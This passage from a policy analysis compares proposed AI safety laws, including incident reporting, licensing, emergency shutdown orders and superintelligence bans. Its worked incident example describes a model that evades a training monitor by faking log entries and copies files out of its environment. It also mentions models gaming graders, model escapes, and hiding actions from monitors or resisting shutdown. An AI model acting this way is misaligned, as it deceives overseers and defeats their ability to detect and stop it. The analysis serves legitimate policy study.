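The bill handles this difficulty by leaving the methods to the IVOs. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and techniques, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. IVOs could try different approaches and update them faster than a federal agency could rewrite a regulation. But an official who can't tell whether a model is safe may also struggle to tell whether an IVO's method of checking is sound. The bill allows panels of outside experts to help.

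Developers would choose and pay their own IVOs, so an IVO known for leniency might attract more customers. The bill guards against this mainly by requiring an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and by letting it lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to have acceptable safeguards. It keeps the licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The bill also protects an IVO from lawsuits by injured people, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few firms would accept this work if a single mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. But the immunity leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for poor work, which may not deter a small firm much.

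An IVO could recommend changes but not order them, though regulations could specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could consider an emergency order.

The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers must hire an IVO within a year of the first licence being granted to an IVO with spare capacity. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and that licence came six months after the rules, developers would have until about the end of 2028. If no suitable organisation were ever licensed, they would never have to hire one.

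### How the June draft differed

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act draft seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act came out in July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would have required every large developer to hire an IVO to verify its compliance and judge the adequacy of its safeguards every six months. The FRONTIER Act instead has ordinary auditors check compliance once a year and reserves IVOs for the very largest companies. This would lower costs for mid-sized developers, but nobody outside those companies would have to judge whether their frameworks are good enough.

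The draft also followed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and required the reports to go to CAISI. The draft's definition of an incident did not require anyone to get hurt, but it left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill added deception to the definition, shortened the deadline to 72 hours and introduced the registration duty.

The draft prohibited AI companies from retaliating against staff who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law, although it did not require an anonymous internal reporting channel. None of the nine sections in the summary of the revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office deals with whistleblowers.

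### One incident under each set of rules

Suppose a very large developer with research staff in California, New York and Illinois has finished pre-training a model with 1.2×10^26 operations. During reinforcement learning, a monitoring program checks for forbidden actions, such as copying files out of the training environment. The model learns to evade the program by writing false log entries. At 9 a.m. on Monday 5 April 2027, employees compare the logs with network records and find 400 copied files. They conclude that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The table assumes that both federal texts are in force, although neither is law.

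| Rules | Who hears from the developer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers the information | None |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 20 April |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m., Thursday 8 April |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 9 a.m., Thursday 8 April |
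| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI, but only if the event fits another category of incident | Tuesday 20 April |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 9 a.m., Thursday 8 April |

If the copied files put someone's life at risk, any of the American texts would also require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 6 April. New York's law would apply only if the model was developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

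Under the FRONTIER Act, the incident could also set off a second round of reports. The bill doesn't explicitly require the developer to tell its IVO about the incident, though the IVO has a right to see records on request and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment. If the IVO learns of the incident and decides on 12 April that its last favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this to both the Under Secretary and the developer by 19 April. If the IVO reports on 19 April, the developer has until 26 April to tell the IVO how it will respond. The Under Secretary must then have that response and the IVO's opinion of it by 10 May, when the training run may well be over.

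Whether an incident is reported depends largely on the employees' conclusion about catastrophic risk. Models often find ways to fool the programs that grade them, and a developer that reported every faked test result would overwhelm the agencies with trivial reports. The laws therefore cover only deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. But the developer makes that judgement first, under pressure to finish the run. If it decides the episode was an ordinary training glitch, the government may never learn of it, although the Illinois auditor might find the records a year later.

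The stage of training matters too. The smaller model from the earlier example, with 7.2×10^25 operations in pre-training, is still below the threshold halfway through its reinforcement learning, at 9×10^25. SB 53 already covers its developer if the company plans to cross the threshold, but the duty to report incidents applies to the company's "frontier models", which the law defines by the computing used to train them. A company could argue that its unfinished model isn't a frontier model yet. The state could answer that SB 53 refers to initiating the training of a frontier model, which makes little sense unless an unfinished model can count. A drafter could settle this by extending the incident rules to any model the developer intends to train past the threshold.

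## Requiring government-set safeguards or a licence

Under published safety frameworks, each developer decides how much danger is acceptable. A stricter law could have the government set minimum standards and punish companies that fall short. American carmakers work under such rules. They certify that their own new models meet federal safety standards, and no official has to approve the cars before sale. But drug companies need permission before selling a new medicine. An AI licence would resemble the drug system and could be required before a training run starts, before staff begin using the model, or before release. Neither Britain nor the United States requires one, and most of the detailed proposals are American.

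### SB 1047 and duties before training

The fullest attempt to impose safety duties before training came from California in 2024. Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the state Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but not to get a licence. The state attorney general could have asked a court to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

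The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Because the test used average prices, a company could not have avoided it by negotiating a lower price. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated both compute thresholds yearly, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. In the earlier cost example, 10^26 operations cost $225 million. At that price, a run of fewer than about 4.4×10^25 operations costs less than $100 million, so lowering the main threshold below that number would have had no effect.

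Before starting a covered run, a developer would have had to:

- protect the model from theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and put senior staff in charge of following it

The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for catastrophic risks, including those from later modifications, and when it would order a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. This requirement might have prevented disputes like the later one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

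After training, the developer would have had to assess the model before releasing it or using it for anything other than training, testing or legal compliance. It could not have gone ahead if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The requirement would have covered internal use, such as a company's engineers writing code with a new model, where SB 53 is much weaker.

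Cloud providers would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power for a covered run, and be able to shut it off. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For the $270 million run in the earlier example, the maximum would have been $27 million for a first violation and $81 million for a later one. The court could also have awarded damages. If a developer started a run without a protocol and nothing went wrong, the attorney general's main remedy would have been a court order.

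A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered, among other things, how the developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This would have given judges a concrete benchmark, but weak precautions might have looked reasonable if every leading developer took them.

The timing of the duties would also have been a problem for models that crossed the threshold late. If reinforcement learning counted towards the threshold, a developer that decided partway through training to exceed 10^26 operations would already have missed a deadline that fell before training began.

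### The arguments over the bill and the veto

Dark Reading's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes AI Safety Bill Aimed at Big Tech Players* reported that opponents dismissed the bill as a response to unrealistic "doomsday" fears. Wiener told the broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to cause these harms, and that large models could make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that he also called the bill a "commonsense measure" to put companies' existing commitments into law. The point about existing commitments is a good answer to complaints about the cost of testing but a weaker one to complaints about liability, because a company can break a voluntary promise without a state attorney general suing it for damages.

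Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024). Critics were especially worried about its effect on open-weight models. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies the developer controlled, so publishing the weights would have remained legal. But the developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies from causing critical harm, and it can't supervise copies on other people's computers.

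Read literally, the bill's definition of modified copies left out any copy that somebody had fine-tuned for $10 million or less, although removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that. A court might have read the duty more broadly, because the protocol still had to address modifications in general. The literal reading would have placed a lighter burden on open-weight developers than they feared, but it would also have given the public less protection than the bill's supporters wanted.

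Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, giving three main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). The first was that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Later research on algorithmic efficiency supports this concern. However, that concern is a reason to cover more models, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

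He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection seems weak against a law on catastrophic misuse, though it would be sensible against a law on medical software, because the same model weights can be used to summarise emails and to help plan a cyberattack.

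Newsom's third reason was that regulation should be based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. This is harder to dismiss, since no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time. But a law meant to apply before the first such model can't draw on experience with one. Newsom himself agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

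The day he vetoed the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that he had enlisted AI experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 built on its recommendations. SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's idea of a published safety plan but dropped its shutdown duty and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

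### Federal plans for a licence

Licensing was proposed in Congress before SB 1047. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a federal licensing agency at a Senate hearing in May 2023. That September, the senators who led the hearing, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for an AI law. Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To qualify, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework had no compute threshold, and it left open how dangerous a model would have to be for the body to refuse a licence.

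Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower plan in April 2024. It dealt only with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and started from a threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer would notify the government before a training run and follow security standards during it, but would need a licence only for release. Officials could license a low-risk model for open-weight release and limit a riskier one to vetted customers. The senators turned the plan into a bill in December 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

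Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make government testing compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the model's design. The department's testers would try to get around the safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers might, and look for dangers such as loss of control and threats to infrastructure.

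A developer could not deploy a covered model, or publish its weights, unless it was complying with the programme. But the bill, as described, sets no safety standard that a model must meet, so a company that provided all the required information could still release a model after receiving an alarming report. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licences. It would also have to develop options, including nationalisation, in case the tests suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

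The fine for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a full quarter of fines would total about $92 million, under 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The fine therefore seems unlikely to hurt the largest companies, though Biometric Update considers it high enough to do so.

Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has said that testing before deployment is important but not enough, and has urged Congress to combine it with incident reports. The bill has no standing system for such reports. Holding several companies' weights would also make the department a more tempting target for spies than an office that held only their reports.

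### The return of binding standards in 2026

The escapes and hacks of summer 2026 revived these ideas. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill to create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. They were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting this duty, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

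On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, arguing that the government should set binding safety standards because companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they also called for compulsory independent evaluations before a company uses a model internally, and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

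California's governor changed course in the same month. Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported. The results came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations:

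- The state would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow.
- Independent bodies would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. California already has part of the system in law. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The baseline standards would need new legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra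 promised to move quickly on it in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The other reactions in that article are all favourable, but the governor's office supplied them.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would grade AI models much as the US government grades nuclear and biological hazards. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards for each within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check whether each model's safeguards matched its level while the company was building it.

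The comparison with nuclear and biological hazards is useful but imperfect, because planned compute, the nearest equivalent measure for an untrained model, is a much rougher guide to danger. The Department of Energy can sort a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, and biosafety levels rely on what scientists already know about a microbe. The safeguards could still follow the same pattern, with tighter security and fewer staff given access to the weights if tests show that a model is more dangerous. The proposal is vague about what happens when a company refuses to comply, and describes penalties only for companies that supply AI for military and intelligence work.

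By early December, members of Congress had several stronger proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models against government standards before both internal use and release. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but still contains no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

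Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will be about eleven times as large by then.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who decides what is safe enough | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safeguards before training; no release at unreasonable risk | Developer, then a court if the state sues | Vetoed in 2024 |
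| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Licence for developers | Independent oversight body | Outline from 2023 |
| Romney plan | Notice before training; licence before release | Federal oversight body | Bill expired in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Government testing before deployment | Developer, after the tests | Introduced |
| California recommendations | State standards and independent testing | State | Awaiting legislation |
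| Hazard-scale framework | Safeguards to match each hazard level | Federal agencies | Proposal |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Commerce Department regulator | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal use and release | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |

### What an official could know before a run

Like the reports proposed in 2024, an application filed before a training run could describe the developer's plans and security but not what the new model will be able to do. Officials could also check the shutdown procedure and ask for test results from the previous model and from smaller experiments, but these would not establish the new model's capabilities with certainty. A licence to start training would therefore mostly certify that the company is competent and careful, and would give little assurance about any particular run.

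That is still useful, because good security matters most if the model turns out to be dangerous. But it gives officials a poor basis for refusing a careful company. If they refused a run because the model might help with biological weapons, they would be relying on a forecast that neither they nor the company could make reliably.

Licences for release rest on better evidence, since testers can examine the finished model, but testers could still make frequent mistakes. Suppose that regulators test 200 models, 10 of which are too dangerous to release. If the tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones, regulators will block 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and approve one dangerous model. Further testing could clear some of the 19 but would add delay. A licence for release also does nothing to prevent theft or internal use of a model before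 release.

Spreading the decisions over the run avoids part of the problem. The Romney plan did this simply, with notice and security standards first and a licence later. California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act go further by bringing in testers before the company uses or releases the model. An official could approve the security plan before training starts, then require tests after pre-training and again after reinforcement learning. The last round would matter most, because reinforcement learning can add abilities that the earlier tests could not find.

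Another response to the lack of knowledge is to let developers proceed and make them pay for any harm that results. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, recommends applying the rule that American courts already use for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The company pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, so nobody has to agree in advance on what reasonable precautions are. This works much better for cases like the Hugging Face hack than for a disaster that costs more than everything the company owns.

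### Delay and capture

Waiting for permission can be expensive if the developer's chips sit idle. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $4.8 million a day, so 90 idle days during a review would cost $432 million, more than the $270 million training run. In practice, a developer would apply early and use the chips for other work while it waited. The delay would still help competitors. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a rival that starts three months later can train an equally capable model with about a third fewer operations.

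Reviews tend to take longer than planned because officials get blamed for approving a product that causes a disaster, but rarely for delaying a useful one. A shortage of testing staff makes the delays worse. Suppose five companies each submit four models or major updates a year, and each review occupies one of the agency's two testing teams for six weeks. The agency will receive 20 submissions a year but can review only about 17, so the queue will grow every year.

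Some supporters of strict rules regard slower releases as a benefit. OpenAI's former safety lead argued that releases need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as at nuclear power plants (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Examiners who work inside a company could shorten the final review, since they would already know the model. A deadline would limit the wait, but the law must then specify what happens when officials miss it. With automatic approval, an understaffed agency would grant licences without finishing its reviews, while automatic refusal would penalise companies for the agency's delays.

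Capture happens when the companies a regulator oversees gain so much influence that its decisions serve their interests. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, has warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy. AI regulators would be especially vulnerable to capture because a few companies employ so many of the experts. Officials would need those companies to explain the tests, and might hope to work for them later. An established developer could recommend tests that its own models pass easily.

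Licences could also keep out new competitors, though how much depends on the threshold. If an application cost $5 million, it would add about 2 per cent to the $225 million cost of a run at a threshold of 10^26 operations, but about 22 per cent at a threshold of 10^25. OpenAI's record is poor evidence for or against this, since Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023 but a year later the company opposed SB 1047, which required no licence.

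Supporters reply that companies already write their own safety rules, so even a partly captured regulator could be an improvement. Officials would have to publish their standards, and outsiders could challenge those standards in court. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would not depend on developers for fees, unlike the verification organisations in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. They could still grow too close to the staff they work beside every day, so an agency would probably want to rotate them between companies and restrict the jobs they can take afterwards.

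## Powers to pause or ban training

A licensing system makes a developer wait until officials approve its model, whereas emergency powers let it carry on until an official orders it to stop. A ban is stricter than both, because no amount of care or testing would make the forbidden model legal. Lawmakers proposed emergency powers and bans in 2026, but by early December neither Britain nor the United States had a national law of either kind.

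American officials have already caused AI models to be taken offline by using a law written for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. A power designed for AI could be more precise and specify how long a restriction lasts.

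### Emergency orders

Members of the House introduced two bills with such powers on 23 July 2026: the FRONTIER Act and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The kill switch bill, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would also require companies to be able to shut their models down, like SB 1047. Its supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation and the campaign group ControlAI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

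| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Evidence needed | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| What an order can stop | Development, release or internal use, in whole or in part | A model's output, users' access or the whole system; training not mentioned |
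| How long it lasts | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No limit stated |
| Appeal | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court once the order is final | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce act before anyone is hurt. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is itself a chance of a disaster. Read literally, the definition would therefore cover a present risk of a disaster ten years away, and the word "imminent" would add very little. A court would probably require some urgency anyway, but the bill could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated period.

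The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. The Secretary would also have to give written reasons for a final order. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, the department would have to apply them to the model before a final order. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so the Secretary might issue an order without a technical assessment.

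An order could be narrow. For example, it could stop employees from using a model for cybersecurity work, or let training continue once the company has disconnected the model from the internet. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, which would cover some of the distillation that the bill's compute threshold misses. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it.

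The power may not apply to a training run in its early weeks, because an order must concern a frontier model. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example might not count as one until day 47 of its 56-day run.

Before stopping that run with a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. After the order, the company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer, but the department would have to show the company its evidence and prove that the evidence was adequate. Courts could consider only constitutional claims until the Secretary issued a final order, perhaps 45 days after the run stopped. A court could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise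 unlawful.

Together, the two orders could stop the run for 135 days without renewal. At $4.8 million a day for 100,000 idle chips, the company would lose $216 million before it could go to court and $648 million over the full 135 days, unless it found other work for the chips. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a rival starting when the pause ended could train an equally capable model with about half the operations.

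The maximum fine of $10 million a day is about twice what those idle chips cost. A company with 300,000 idle chips would lose $14.4 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to disobey and pay the fine for a single continuing violation. The bill's prison terms of up to 10 years for wilful violations should discourage that.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration therefore couldn't avoid the time limits by using export controls for the same purpose, although it might cite a different reason for them.

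The kill switch bill lets the government act only after a covered incident. Such an incident occurs if a model interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides its actions from a monitoring system, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. The definition also includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which is broad enough to cover many ordinary software failures. The main protection against overuse is that the government's response must be proportionate.

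These events count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". This sensibly protects testers who provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but it might also exclude the Hugging Face attack, which Lieu cited as showing the need for the bill. Roll Call reported that OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended once the models left the test environment. Counting any unauthorised effect on outside computers would remove the doubt about whether such attacks are covered.

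The bill mainly concerns models that customers already use. It covers a company only if the company sells access to a system built with more than $100 million of computing and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. A research laboratory that spent $12 billion but had no revenue would be exempt. If officials ordered a covered company to stop a model's output, reinforcement learning would also stop, because it depends on the model's attempts at tasks. It is less clear whether officials could halt pre-training.

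An order under the kill switch bill would have no expiry date, but the company could go straight to a federal appeals court. The FRONTIER Act limits how long an order can last but makes the company wait to go before a judge. A drafter could combine the FRONTIER Act's time limits with immediate access to a court.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, while they were still working on the text. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises due process and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It does not specify who would give the order, what evidence they would need, whether they could stop training, how long the order would last or how a company could appeal.

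Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for companies' risk officers, warns that such wording leaves officials to decide under pressure what counts as an emergency. California's proposed shutdown power has the same weakness, and Britain would need to avoid it if it adopted the pause power proposed by the Commons committee. A list of specific triggers, as in the kill switch bill, is easier to apply but will miss dangers nobody thought to list. The law could combine such a list with a general power, and require a higher standard of proof for anything not on the list.

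### What stopping a run involves

OpenAI has already paused its largest training runs voluntarily. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

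Halting a run need not destroy much work, because the developer can restart from the last saved copy of the weights. Stopping a misbehaving model quickly is harder. OpenAI now has a central system meant to stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce another 3,500 in that time, enough for a short program, and many copies may be running at once. The total delay also includes the time before someone gives the order, so it depends mostly on how soon people or monitoring software notice the problem.

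The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI has not said what it cost, but idling the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example for that long would cost about $53 million, a fifth of its $270 million run. OpenAI's frontier training now has no live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam has pushed to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, which would reduce the need for emergency orders (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

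The pause suggests that 45 days may be long enough to repair a faulty test environment. It is weaker evidence that 45 days would be enough to remove a dangerous ability from the model itself, which might take much longer. OpenAI also decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, whereas an official deciding whether to lift an emergency order would need enough access and expertise to check the company's repairs.

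### Britain's superintelligence bill

An emergency order identifies a particular model, so the developer knows what it must stop, but a ban applies to everyone from the start and has to describe in advance what it forbids. Two proposals from 2026 would ban artificial superintelligence, which roughly means AI so capable that people could not control it. Both define it by its abilities and set no compute threshold.

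ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, wrote the British proposal. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill, which comes from an individual member of Parliament instead of the government. These bills rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control.

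ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security through its "capabilities to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally order the weights and the hardware to be destroyed.

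A developer could not reliably apply that definition to a planned run, because nobody can predict whether the finished model will be able to overpower an army. The bill therefore also restricts "precursor skills", which include hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all with little human direction. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, so a company that trains a model specifically to break into computers would know that it was breaking the law.

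The answer is much less clear for a company that plans a run of 1.2×10^26 operations to build a better coding assistant. A model that writes better software will probably also be better at finding and exploiting flaws in it. The company doesn't intend to build a hacking tool, but it could still be reckless. If its work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, under the bill that would create a presumption that the work had carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the company had handled the risk worse than a reasonable developer would. The company might not learn that the presumption applied until it had finished the run and tested the model.

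The Home Secretary would have to make regulations prescribing precautions for developers, such as filtering the training data and not rewarding dangerous behaviour during reinforcement learning. But following these precautions would not be a complete defence, and most of the bill's offences would apply three months after enactment even if the regulations weren't ready. The offences also have no minimum model size, so a university group training a small model for security research could be covered. Compute matters mainly for monitoring, because the government could require major suppliers of computing power to keep records of their customers.

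The rule on automating AI research is easier to apply before a run. It would make it an offence to pursue AI research in which AI systems set or shape the goals, designs or methods unless a person approves each material stage in advance. A company could write an approval procedure before starting, although it might disagree with prosecutors about what counts as a material stage.

The bill also contains powers to stop work immediately. The Home Secretary could give a company a suspension notice for a suspected or likely violation that might contribute to superintelligence, and the bill sets no limit on how long the suspension could last. If a precursor skill posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction for up to six months, even to a company that had broken no rule. To renew the direction, the Home Secretary would have to review the evidence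 and give Parliament reasons. The bill provides no appeal, so a company would presumably have to ask a court to review whether the Home Secretary had acted lawfully.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American proposal on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), but several employees of AI companies support it. They include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke for himself and not for the company.

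*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many different areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the American government.

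The word "match" makes the ban much wider than its title suggests. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI with roughly human-level abilities across most kinds of thinking. A prosecutor could argue that the ban covered a model already on sale, while OpenAI could reply that Astra still falls short of people at many tasks. The summary doesn't specify which tasks count, or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, so a developer planning a more capable model than Astra would have good reason to worry that the ban covered it but no test to determine whether it did.

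The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set up rules and a review process. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The summary sets no deadline for the agency, so the length of the pause would depend on how quickly it could hire staff and write rules. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution.

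### Compute limits and ability limits

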